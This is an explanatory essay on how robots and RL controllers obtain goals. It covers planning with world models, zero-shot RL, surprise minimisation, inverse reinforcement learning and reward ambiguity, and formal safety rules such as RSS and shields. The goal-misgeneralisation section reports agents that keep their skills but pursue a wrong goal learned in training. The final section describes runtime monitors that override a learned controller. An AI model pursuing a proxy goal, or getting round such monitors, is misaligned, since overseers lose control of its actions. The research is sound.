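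To give the robot a task, a person supplies a photograph of the desired result. Let $E$ be the network that turns an image into features, and $P$ the world model. From the current image $x_k$ and gripper position $s_k$, the program looks for the actions

$$\arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\; \big\lVert P(a_1,\dots,a_T;\; s_k, E(x_k)) - E(x_{\text{goal}}) \big\rVert_1 .$$

The predicted scene should match the goal picture as closely as possible, measured in features instead of pixels. The program samples 800 candidates, samples again around the best of them, and repeats this for ten rounds. The robot carries out the first action, takes a new picture, and plans again. Each action takes 16 seconds to plan.

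The team tested V-JEPA 2-AC on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. It picked up and placed a cup correctly in 80% of 20 trials, and a box in 65%. Octo, a model trained by imitation that also accepts goal pictures, succeeded in 15% and 10%. For these tasks, people gave V-JEPA 2-AC three pictures to work towards in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 steps: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the final result. The training used no reward, as the paper says, but these pictures and step counts specify the goal in considerable detail.

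If the program maximised the distance instead of minimising it, it would plan to move away from the picture, using the same world model without retraining. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026), which uses V-JEPA 2-AC in its experiments, accordingly lists the cost function as a task-specific part of planning.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) describe the successor to V-JEPA 2-AC in *RoboJEPA*. They trained world models with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of recorded actions from 12 types of robot, some of them simulated, and gave the robot only one picture of the final state. On a real arm, the largest model succeeded in 67% of attempts at grasping, 50% at lifting, and 27% at picking up and placing an object. The last figure is lower than V-JEPA 2-AC's, but V-JEPA 2-AC had three pictures for that task and the test set-ups differed, so this does not show that the new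 model is worse.

Prediction improves with computing power at a rate that the team could forecast. A curve fitted to models with up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Better prediction also enabled new behaviour. In one simulated task, the arm had to push an object and return to its starting position, so only the object's place in the picture changed. Models began to succeed only above about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations of training. More computing power makes the predicted result of an action more accurate, but it does not supply the goal picture. For the real robot, researchers still made the goal pictures by running a pre-programmed movement and positioning the object by hand.

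Yann LeCun, a leading advocate of self-supervised learning who co-wrote V-JEPA 2, separated prediction from goals in his design for autonomous machines. *VJEPA* (2026), a paper on a probabilistic variant of the method, summarises his view that machines should learn to predict at several levels of detail without explicitly modelling rewards. But his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* includes a cost module, which measures how undesirable a state is. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed, and another part learns to predict the intrinsic cost of future states. The planner chooses actions whose predicted results have a low cost. The designers have to write the intrinsic cost, because the world model learns only what would happen.

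### Supplying the reward after training

Planning requires a search before every action. Zero-shot reinforcement learning avoids this search by training a family of controllers in advance, without a reward, and selecting one when somebody supplies a reward. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduced the best-known version, the forward-backward method.

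The method learns features $\varphi(s)$ of each state and approximates any later reward as a weighted sum of them, $r(s) \approx \varphi(s)^\top z$. It also learns a function $F(s,a,z)$, which predicts the discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action $a$ and then follows controller $\pi_z$. The value of the action is then

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z,$$

and $\pi_z$ takes the action with the highest value. In the corridor, two features could mark the east and west exits. The weights $z = (1,-1)$ would send the robot east, and $(-1,1)$ would send it west.

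To find the weights for a new task, the user assigns a reward to a sample of $N$ recorded states, and the program computes

$$z_r = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r(s_i)\,B(s_i),$$

where $B(s)$ is another learned description of the state. Reversing every reward reverses $z_r$, so one trained network contains controllers for opposite goals. The user's rewards decide which one runs.

Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, found that when the recordings explored the environment well, this approach reached 85% of the performance of ordinary reinforcement learning, which has access to the reward during training. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts the figure at about 80% and reports that a small number of states labelled with rewards is enough at test time. However, Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Task Inference for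 Behavior Foundation Models*, caution that assigning those rewards can take significant effort if nobody has a formula for them. Their program tries out behaviours, observes the rewards, and identifies the task within a few episodes. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, makes a similar proposal for cases where the reward comes directly from a user's reactions. Both proposals change how the user communicates the reward, but the user still has to provide it.

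The features also limit which goals a user can express. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact answer for every reward requires at least as many features as there are combinations of state and action. A world with 100 positions and four actions would need 400 features, and a continuous world would need infinitely many. With fewer features, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the estimated values. The paper's simpler version of the method, which learns the features for one fixed controller, improved average performance by 24% across ten test domains but is still subject to this limit.

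A short list of features may represent safety goals badly. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the usual way of fitting the weights minimises the error over all states, and can therefore misrepresent the few states where the reward is high. A large penalty for a rare event such as a collision would presumably have the same problem. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports another limitation, which is that a trained family of controllers adapts to new rewards in a fixed environment but fails across environments.

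On a real robot, engineers add goals during training as well. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, trained a controller for a humanoid robot with 29 joints in simulation and then ran it on the physical machine. The user can give it a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to follow. Their training objective is

$$F^\top z + \lambda_D\, Q_D + \lambda_R\, Q_R .$$

The first term rewards progress on the task that $z$ encodes. $Q_D$, which also depends on $z$, rewards movements that resemble those in a collection of human motion recordings. $Q_R$ penalises unsafe behaviour, such as pushing a joint to its limit, in the same way for every task. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), which introduced human motion to this method, explains that undirected exploration rarely finds useful movements for a complicated and unstable body. The engineers therefore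 built in what nearly every user would want, such as an undamaged robot, and left the choice of task to the user.

### Controllers that avoid surprise

The strongest apparent counterexample to the two-reward limit is a controller that learns useful behaviour with no task reward at all. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, built one that only tries to avoid surprise. At each step it receives the reward

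$$r_t = \log p_{t-1}(s_t),$$

where $p_{t-1}$ is a probability model fitted to the states it has seen so far in the episode. A state with probability 0.5 earns −0.69, while a state with probability 0.01 earns −4.6, so the controller seeks out familiar states.

In Tetris, where falling blocks fill the board unless the player clears them, this controller learned to play almost perfectly. After training, it survived as reliably as one penalized for losing. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, and in the shooting game Doom the controller learned to dodge fireballs.

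However, minimising surprise is itself a specified objective, and reversing it changes how the controller behaves. Berseth and colleagues also tested controllers that seek novelty, which get more reward for more surprising states. In Tetris, these controllers built ever more varied heaps of blocks and their scores got worse, and in the cliff task they jumped off. The two objectives are close to the proof's pair of rewards, though they are not exact opposites, because novelty is measured against all past experience and SMiRL's surprise only within an episode. Whether a controller plays these games well or disastrously depends on which objective the engineer chooses, and nothing in the games makes one choice correct.

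The environment supplies the rest of the goal. Blocks, fireballs and shoves keep disturbing the controller, so it has to act skilfully to keep its surroundings familiar, and the researchers chose tasks in which familiar surroundings are also what the player wants. They expect the method to do poorly on most Atari games, where little happens unless the player acts. When nothing disturbs a controller, it can minimise surprise by staying still, as a car could by staying in its garage. Nothing disturbs the robot in the two-exit corridor, and if it stays put it soon predicts its own position with near certainty, so it would never leave, whichever exit was the good one.

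Keeping a car stable among the disturbances of real roads might protect the car, but it doesn't ensure the safety of other people. A lorry can stay upright and on course through a collision that kills a cyclist. The controller's behaviour also depends strongly on which observations the designer includes, according to Berseth and colleagues, who suggest using this choice to design tasks. A later paper on pricing energy for office workers, *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021), added the surprise term to an energy reward instead of replacing the reward with it.

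Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed to explain how brains work, includes the goal more openly. In this theory, an agent acts so that its observations match the ones it expects, and it expects the observations that suit it. Researchers call these expectations prior preferences. A heating controller, for example, could have a preference for temperatures $T$ around 20 °C, in the form of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The logarithm of this preference is

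$$\log p(T) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(T-20)^2 + \text{constant},$$

which is the cost function that a control engineer would write for a thermostat. In general, any reward $r(o)$ becomes a preference by setting $p(o)$ proportional to $e^{r(o)}$. The full theory also values actions that provide information, which needs no preference about the result, but information alone would not make the heating controller choose 20 °C over 5 °C.

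Supporters have had to explain why such an agent would not sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark replied in 2012 that animals do not expect to spend their lives in dark rooms, because evolution gave them other expectations. That is a reasonable answer for animals, since evolution removed the lineages whose expectations led them to starve, and survival in effect served as a grade for behaviour. A new controller has no such history, so its designers have to provide the preferences. They can do this with SMiRL too. When the researchers put a checkerboard pattern into the controller's memory before a game of Tetris, the controller arranged the blocks into a similar pattern.

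### Christiano's case against relying on learned concepts

Even if someone has to state the goal, unlabelled data might make it easier to state. Many AI researchers hoped that unsupervised learning would discover the concepts that people use, such as "person", "safe" or "what the owner wants". A user could then give instructions in those terms, and the machine would pursue what people care about instead of an approximation built from feedback.

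In Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that researchers should not count on a system's internal concepts being precise enough, or similar enough to human concepts, to specify goals. He recommends assuming only that engineers can train a system to do well on tasks where they can give it feedback. Nobody knows what future unsupervised learning will look like, he argues, so detailed assumptions about it are probably wrong. Researchers can already test and understand methods that use feedback, and those methods will probably remain part of future systems because many unsupervised approaches still need supervised training to turn their features into useful behaviour.

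Christiano illustrates the difference with a network that learns to recognise scenes containing people. If it learns from human labels, a more capable network should reproduce those labels more accurately, including the labellers' mistakes. He thinks there is no basis yet for expecting an unsupervised network to learn which scenes really contain people and so be right even where the labellers are wrong. He thinks there is even less basis for expecting this with vaguer concepts such as "good".

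His claim is about how to do research, not a prediction that unsupervised learning will fail. He expects that machines will eventually learn the meaning of a new word from very few examples, and says that better unsupervised learning should make people more optimistic about controlling AI. He also considers it a reasonable hypothesis that machines will correctly understand instructions given in ordinary language.

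The development of chatbots has since supported part of each view. Networks that learned to predict text acquired many human concepts, and they now follow instructions that nobody prepared them for individually. But developers used demonstrations and human feedback to turn those networks into assistants, as Christiano expected. Networks also learn some concepts better than others. In tests by Zholus and colleagues, the robot model $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 53% of the time when text instructions told it to pick up and place an object, but never when they told it to lift one, although picking up an object involves lifting it. The researchers suspect that the word "lift" was too rare in its training data. Anyone who states a safety goal in words needs to check that the machine connects those words to the right behaviour, which requires feedback on what the machine does.

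### Sutton's claim that prediction is not a goal

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a more fundamental objection in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that language models do have a goal, to predict the next word. Sutton replied that this is not a substantive goal, because predicting incoming words does not change anything in the world. In his view, intelligence consists of achieving goals, and without a goal nothing makes one action better than another.

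Patel responded in an essay soon afterwards, arguing that learning to predict human text gives a model a useful starting point from which reinforcement learning can train it to solve problems. He pointed to models that had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, compared the prediction stage to evolution, since animals are also born with a great deal already in place. Both replies defend prediction well as preparation, but neither shows that it supplies a goal, because in Patel's example the reward for a correct solution comes later and from outside the text.

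Systems that influence what they have to predict pose a better challenge to Sutton. His description is accurate for a network trained on a fixed recording, because its predictions cannot change the next frame. In closed loop, a controller rewarded for accurate predictions can improve its score by making the world more predictable, as SMiRL does in Tetris. Prediction then becomes a goal that affects the world, though not necessarily the goal the designer intended. A car with this objective could score well by staying behind a slow lorry, because the back of the lorry would fill its view and hardly change.

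## Inferring the goal from recorded behaviour

A controller needs a goal, but nobody has to write it down if people's behaviour reveals it. People act for reasons, so recordings of their actions are evidence of what they wanted. If a driver brakes for every pedestrian, a program can infer that the driver wants to avoid hitting anyone. The controller then pursues a reward estimated from people's actions or preferences.

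### From actions to a reward

Inverse reinforcement learning starts with recorded behaviour and searches for a reward that explains it. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) describes the method for data that list situations, actions and next situations, but no rewards.

The method needs an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is that they favour better actions but sometimes take worse ones, and do so less often the more it costs them:

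$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}}, \qquad Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sum_{a'} e^{Q(s',a')}\Big].$$

$Q$ is again the value of an action, and the logarithm is a smoothed version of the maximum over the next actions. The program adjusts $r$ until these probabilities match the recorded actions. Engineers can then train a controller on the fitted reward with ordinary reinforcement learning.

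In the version of the stop-sign example with cross traffic, 20 drivers rolled and 80 stopped when a car was crossing, while 880 rolled and 20 stopped on an empty road. The designers could describe a roll by two features: it saves time, and it may cut off a crossing car. If each approach is a single choice, the reward for a roll minus the reward for a stop is the logarithm of the ratio of rolls to stops, which is $\ln(880/20) \approx 3.8$ on an empty road and $\ln(20/80) \approx -1.4$ with cross traffic. The fitted reward is therefore 3.8 for saving time and $-1.4 - 3.8 = -5.2$ for cutting off a car.

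A controller that maximises this reward stops for cross traffic and rolls otherwise, as an imitator would, but unlike an imitator it can also apply the two numbers at a roundabout that appears in no recording. Adding a third feature for breaking the law would not help much. Every roll both saves time and breaks the law, so the counts determine only the sum of the values for time and law-breaking. Values of 3.8 and 0 fit the data exactly as well as 10 and −6.2.

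Economists use the same model, for example to infer from doctors' treatment decisions how they weigh risks against benefits. Economists attribute unexplained variation to circumstances the analyst can't see, while machine-learning researchers treat it as part of how the person chooses. Kang proves that both accounts predict the same data when their settings match.

### Preferences and rules

Preference learning fits a reward to people's comparisons instead of their actions. It commonly assumes that a person who compares two recordings with total rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$ prefers the second with probability

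$$\frac{e^{\beta G_2}}{e^{\beta G_1} + e^{\beta G_2}},$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose. With $\beta = 1$, if people prefer a full stop to a roll in 73% of comparisons, the stop must be worth 1 more than the roll.

Perfectly consistent answers contain less information than inconsistent ones. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that consistent answers reveal the order of the results but not the sizes of the differences. Suppose that hurried passengers always rank a roll above a full stop and a full stop above a crash. Values of 11, 10 and 0 fit their answers, and so do 11, 10 and −1,000,000. If rolling causes a crash once in 100,000 passes, its average value under the first set is about 10.9999, so it is better than stopping, which is worth 10. Under the second set,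 rolling is worth only about 1, so stopping is better.

Inconsistent answers reveal the relative sizes only if people's errors follow the assumed formula. Another way to learn them is to ask people to compare gambles, such as a guaranteed delay against a small chance of a crash.

Programs can also infer limits and rules. If couriers in a hurry all drive around a square that they could cross, something probably forbids crossing it. This inference works only because the program already has the information that they are in a hurry.

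In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) learn rules about the order of events from demonstrations. Their program arranges the demonstrations as a tree, in which each branch is one sequence of events, and then merges points that have similar continuations. The resulting diagram of the task's stages also accepts sequences nobody demonstrated.

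In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a charging station, first drying itself on a carpet if it had been in water. The program learned both requirements from five demonstrations in under a hundredth of a second. It also learned that the robot must reach the charger in the next step after leaving the carpet, because the robot did so in every demonstration with a carpet. The researchers point out that this extra requirement is correct if the demonstrator intended it, and that more demonstrations could remove it if not.

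### Always 50 km/h

The same question arises for a driver who always drives at 50 km/h. The driver may be obeying the legal limit, choosing a comfortable speed for this road, or acting out of habit. These explanations make different predictions only when the conditions change, so even a million hours of driving under the same conditions would not distinguish them.

| Conditions | Drives at the limit | Drives for comfort | Drives from habit |
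|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Limit falls to 30 | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| Limit rises to 70 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| Surface becomes rough | 50 | Below 50 | 50 |

Telling all three apart takes two changes, one to the limit and one to the surface. Real drivers also combine motives. Someone who stays at 50 when the limit rises to 70 may find higher speeds uncomfortable but still slow to 30 outside a school. A controller that has inferred only the comfort preference would pass the school at 50.

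### Rewards that explain the same actions

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised the problem in 2000, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. The simplest case is a reward of zero everywhere, under which every behaviour is optimal. A less trivial case adds a bonus for entering a state and takes it back when the controller leaves. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, let

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

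Over a drive of $T$ steps, the added terms cancel in pairs, leaving

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \gamma^k\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the drive, every route from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, so the best route stays the same. Kang presents a theorem for the case where people choose by the softened rule above and the analyst knows the discount and how actions change the state. In that case, two rewards that depend on state and action produce the same behaviour only if they differ in this way.

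This ambiguity is often harmless. A controller that will work in the environment where people recorded the data needs only a reward with the same best actions as the true one. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data are enough to infer such a reward, at least when the amount of data is unlimited. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes that the reward often doesn't need to be identified uniquely.

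A reward learned from recorded behaviour may not work when the controller moves to a new environment. Suppose that on the dry roads in the recordings, braking always stops the car. The data then contain no evidence of how bad it is to brake and slide, so a learned reward can give sliding any value. On ice, that value affects every decision to brake. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, when rewards depend on the next state, the data may leave the reward for an action unconstrained wherever the new environment responds differently to that action.

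### Telling wants from mistakes

A different ambiguity remains even after watching someone in every possible environment. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour $\pi$ with whatever skill and bias the person has. They define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that treats every reward as its opposite, so $(-p)(R) = p(-R)$. Then

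$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

A driver who wants to avoid pedestrians and is good at it therefore behaves, in every situation, exactly like one who wants to hit them and always does the worst possible thing for that purpose. The two-reward proof for unlabelled data did not cover people with goals, because their behaviour gives clues about those goals. This result shows that interpreting the clues requires an assumption about how competent people are.

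A preference for simple explanations does not rule out the second driver, just as it does not rule out a reward's opposite, because the reversed pair adds only two minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show that some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as one in which a person wants nothing and has a fixed response to each situation. They also argue, without proof, that a sensible explanation must be more complicated because it has to include people's many biases and the strength of each.

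If we assume that people usually get what they want, we can rule out the theory that drivers are trying to kill people and failing. Less extreme cases are harder. On the empty road, 880 of 900 drivers rolled through the stop sign. Under the softened choice rule, mistakes are random, so something nearly everyone does counts as a preference. A traffic officer might instead say that those 880 drivers were careless and would rather obey the law. The counts fit both explanations, but the choice between them affects whether an autonomous car should be designed to stop there.

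### What it takes to narrow the goal down

Data from varied conditions solves the 50 km/h case, and ordinary fleet data may already be varied enough, because cars pass 30 and 70 signs every day. Some environments reveal more about the goal than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grid worlds that contain the same kinds of squares in different layouts. Teaching in the first recovers a reward that works in both, but teaching in the second leaves several candidates, some of which fail in the first, because the second layout doesn't allow the routes that would tell them apart. When ordinary driving doesn't distinguish between competing goals, an engineer has to think of those goals and then find or build a road that separates them. This amounts to specifying which distinctions the controller must respect.

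Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of feedback with different ambiguities leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. They add that most sources have similar ambiguities within one environment, so a second source of the same sort may contribute little. For the 50 km/h driver, the quickest way to get another source is to ask the driver why, and the answer is a goal stated by the driver instead of the engineer.

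Assumptions about behaviour come closest to writing the goal directly. Economists often fix the reward of one action in every situation, which lets the data determine the rest. In John Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, this action was replacing the engine, and Kang notes that its cost was part of the model's specification. Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for statements about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They think people share such assumptions, since people often agree about each other's wishes and mistakes, and they hope a few simple ones will let data supply the rest. In the stop sign example, assuming that rolling through is a lapse even when most drivers do it would correct the fitted reward, and this assumption restates the traffic law.

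### Goals that training cannot tell apart

A similar ambiguity can arise when the designers state the reward correctly. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on a video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

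Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. They compare it to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning. "Reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward in every training level, just as the speed limit and the habit both predict 50 km/h. The agents learned "go right", which was apparently easier.

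The researchers found the same pattern in mazes. An agent that had always found cheese in the upper right corner still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. Another agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of the cases the researchers counted. Its training had not determined whether the goal was the colour or the shape. A third agent was trained to open chests with keys, in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with more keys than chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

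In the coin game, placing the coin at a random spot in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. The obstacles and layouts had already varied from level to level, but that had not prevented the failures.

Better prediction doesn't fix this either. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that a more accurate world model can make an agent pursue a wrong goal more competently. Training a car on more driving video could therefore make it better at reaching the wrong result.

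*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines which training objectives allow goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the coin is somewhere unusual in one level out of 1,000. An agent that always runs right loses 10 points there, which lowers its average by only 0.01. Training for a high average can stop at this agent because its average is close to the best possible. Minimax regret instead minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible score in any level, which for this agent is 10 points. The paper proves that goal misgeneralisation can survive approximate training for the average but not approximate training for minimax regret.

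In its grid-world experiments, training on randomly varied levels still produced the failure. Methods that seek out levels with a large shortfall were more robust, although they did not always find the minimax solution. Measuring the shortfall requires a stated reward, so these methods can't help infer what a recorded driver wanted. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) proposes adding a language model's judgement to the training signal.

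### Adding stated limits to a learned goal

Some researchers infer the task from demonstrations and state only the safety limits. In *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning*, Zhou and Li (2017) show why the demonstrations may not be enough. Their simulated agent crosses a grid of 64 cells, some of them unsafe, and moves at random a fifth of the time. The expert's policy has a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps, but the 10,000 demonstrations include only runs that avoided those cells. From these runs, inverse reinforcement learning recovered the location of the goal but treated the unsafe cells like any other low-value cells. The resulting controller had an 82.6% chance of entering one.

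Zhou and Li then added a formula that limits this probability. A program checks whether each candidate controller satisfies the formula. If a controller doesn't, the program returns a set of unsafe paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit. The learner then looks for a reward that brings the controller closer to the expert and further from those paths. With a limit of 20%, the final controller's probability was 19.0%, and with a limit of 5% it was 4.2%.

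In a second test, a car had to climb out of a valley without speeding near either summit. All 2,000 demonstrations obeyed the speed limits, yet the controller that learned from them alone broke the limits with a probability of 69.2%. It had not matched the expert closely by the end of training, so some of this may be poor learning rather than missing information. Safety also cost time:

| Permitted chance of speeding | Actual chance | Average steps to the summit |
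|---|---|---|
| No limit stated | 69.2% | 54 |
| 50% | 47.2% | 55 |
| 30% | 18.9% | 64 |
| 20% | 4.9% | Never arrived within 66 |

The method guarantees that its final controller satisfies the formula if its starting controller does. In the worst case it returns the starting controller, which may leave the car in the valley. The guarantee applies only to the model that the checking program uses, and Zhou and Li built the car's model from sampled data.

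Watanabe and colleagues build the safety rule into how their program learns the task. The program has a setting for how readily it merges stages. When this was set high, the program kept only the requirement to reach the charging station and lost the rule about drying. The researchers then wrote the safety rule as a logical formula: the robot must never enter lava, and after entering water it must not charge until it has visited the carpet or spent ten steps drying, a number they chose themselves. With this formula, the learned task permitted no violation in any trial, whatever the setting.

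Deleting unsafe sequences after learning gives the same guarantee, but it distorts what the program has learned about how people prefer to do the task. Checking the formula at every merge avoided most of this distortion. In the charging example, the average error in the learned probabilities was about 22 times smaller with this method.

A second program plans the robot's actions by treating its surroundings as an opponent. In a simulated underwater mission, the robot had to find a shipwreck and a moving school of fish while avoiding another vehicle. It completed the task in all 1,000 runs in which the fish and the other vehicle moved at random. The plan relies on engineers to supply a map that correctly marks every hazard and a correct description of how the fish and the other vehicle can move.

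## Stating a goal explicitly, and how stated goals fail

Watanabe and colleagues wrote their robot's safety rule as a logical formula. Engineers can also state a goal as a cost function, a constraint or a target state. Each form specifies some aspects of the controller's behaviour and leaves others open.

### Four forms of a stated goal

El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, uses an oven to illustrate three of these forms. As a constraint, the temperature $T$ must always stay below 400°F. As a target state, it must settle at 200°F. The third version uses temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and timing:

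$$G\big(T > 400 \;\rightarrow\; F_{[0,1]}\,G_{[0,10]}\,(T < 400)\big).$$

$G$ means "always", $F$ means "eventually", and the brackets give time limits in seconds. The formula means that whenever the oven gets hotter than 400°F, it must cool below that temperature within one second and stay below it for at least ten seconds. The remaining form is a cost, which could be the squared difference between the oven's temperature and 200°F, plus the price of the electricity.

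| Form | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cost or reward | How much of one thing is worth how much of another | Whether a particular bad result ever happens |
| Constraint | What must never happen | Which permitted behaviour is best |
| Temporal-logic formula | The order and timing of events | Which permitted behaviour is best |
| Target state | Where the system should end up | How long it takes and what happens on the way |

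An oven that stays off satisfies the constraint. One that rises to 401°F for half a second breaks the constraint but can satisfy the formula. One that passes through 500°F can still reach the target.

Under a cost, every violation has a price. If a roll through the stop sign saves time worth 6 and the penalty for rolling is 5, the best controller rolls. A formula can rule this out. Using $U$ for "until", an engineer could write

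$$(\text{not across the line}) \;\; U \;\; (\text{speed} = 0 \text{ and within 2 m of the line}).$$

All 900 rolls violate this formula. The engineer had to choose the 2-metre limit because, without one, a car that stopped a kilometre earlier would comply. The formula also doesn't require the car to check for cross traffic before it moves off.

Engineers can combine different ways of stating a goal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) suggests stating a car's firm requirements, such as never running a red light, in temporal logic and using reinforcement learning for subtler matters, such as how smoothly the passenger likes to travel.

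### A safe following distance

Mobileye's *RSS explained* separates explicit traffic rules, such as speed limits, from implicit ones, such as keeping a safe distance. It says an autonomous car can easily follow the explicit rules. The law covers much of the rest with a duty to take reasonable care, which is too vague to program.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a mathematical version of this duty called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its simplest rule concerns two cars driving in the same direction in one lane. The rear car must stay far enough back to stop in time if the front car suddenly brakes hard. The smallest safe gap is

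$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho)^2}{2\,b_{\text{rear}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\text{front}}}\right\}.$$

| Term | Meaning | Example | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| $v_r$, $v_f$ | Speeds of the rear and front cars | 20 m/s each | Measurement |
| $\rho$ | Time before the rear car starts to brake | 0.5 s | Tests of the car, plus a margin |
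| $a_{\text{accel}}$ | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² | A limit that designers can build in |
| $b_{\text{rear}}$ | Least braking the rear car then applies | 4 m/s² | A choice about comfort, brakes and road |
| $b_{\text{front}}$ | Hardest braking expected of the front car | 8 m/s² | An assumption about a stranger's car |

In the worst case, the rear car accelerates throughout its response time. It covers $20 \times 0.5 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 10.25$ metres and reaches 21 m/s. Braking from that speed at 4 m/s² takes another $21^2/8 = 55.1$ metres, for a total of 65.4 metres. The front car stops in $20^2/16 = 25$ metres. The gap must therefore be at least 40.4 metres, or about two seconds of driving at 20 m/s.

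If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must start braking at 4 m/s² or more within the response time, and keep doing so until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that follows this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car brakes no harder than assumed and does not roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also verifies the rule formally.

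The proof holds for any values of the parameters, so it can't say which values to use. Changing one at a time changes the distance considerably:

| Changed assumption | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Rear car takes 1 s to respond | 56.5 m |

Suppose regulators assume that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but a car with better brakes slows at 10 m/s². A car following 40.4 metres behind and braking at only 4 m/s² would hit it at about 23 km/h. By choosing 8, regulators accept this risk behind every car that can brake harder, in exchange for shorter gaps behind the others. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and argue that regulators should set the parameters.

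Even the meaning of a parameter can be unclear. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) uses $b_{\text{rear}}$ to mean the hardest comfortable braking. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, take it to mean the hardest braking the car can always achieve. If comfortable braking is 4 m/s² and the car can always achieve 6 m/s², the two readings differ by 18 metres.

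### Making a learned controller obey

A runtime monitor can enforce a limit like this on a learned controller even if no one understands the network inside. It checks each proposed action and replaces any that would break the limit. It has to act early. For example, a car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge.

Alshiekh and colleagues call their monitor a shield and illustrate it with a hot-water tank. A learning program operates the inlet valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. The 100-litre tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. Building the shield takes four steps:

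1. Engineers write these requirements in temporal logic.
2. They describe what the tank can do. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out.
3. A program treats the tank as an opponent that always does the worst thing this description allows. It finds every situation from which the valve can still keep the tank safe forever. For this tank, the game has 602 states.
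4. At run time, the shield permits only actions that lead to one of those situations.

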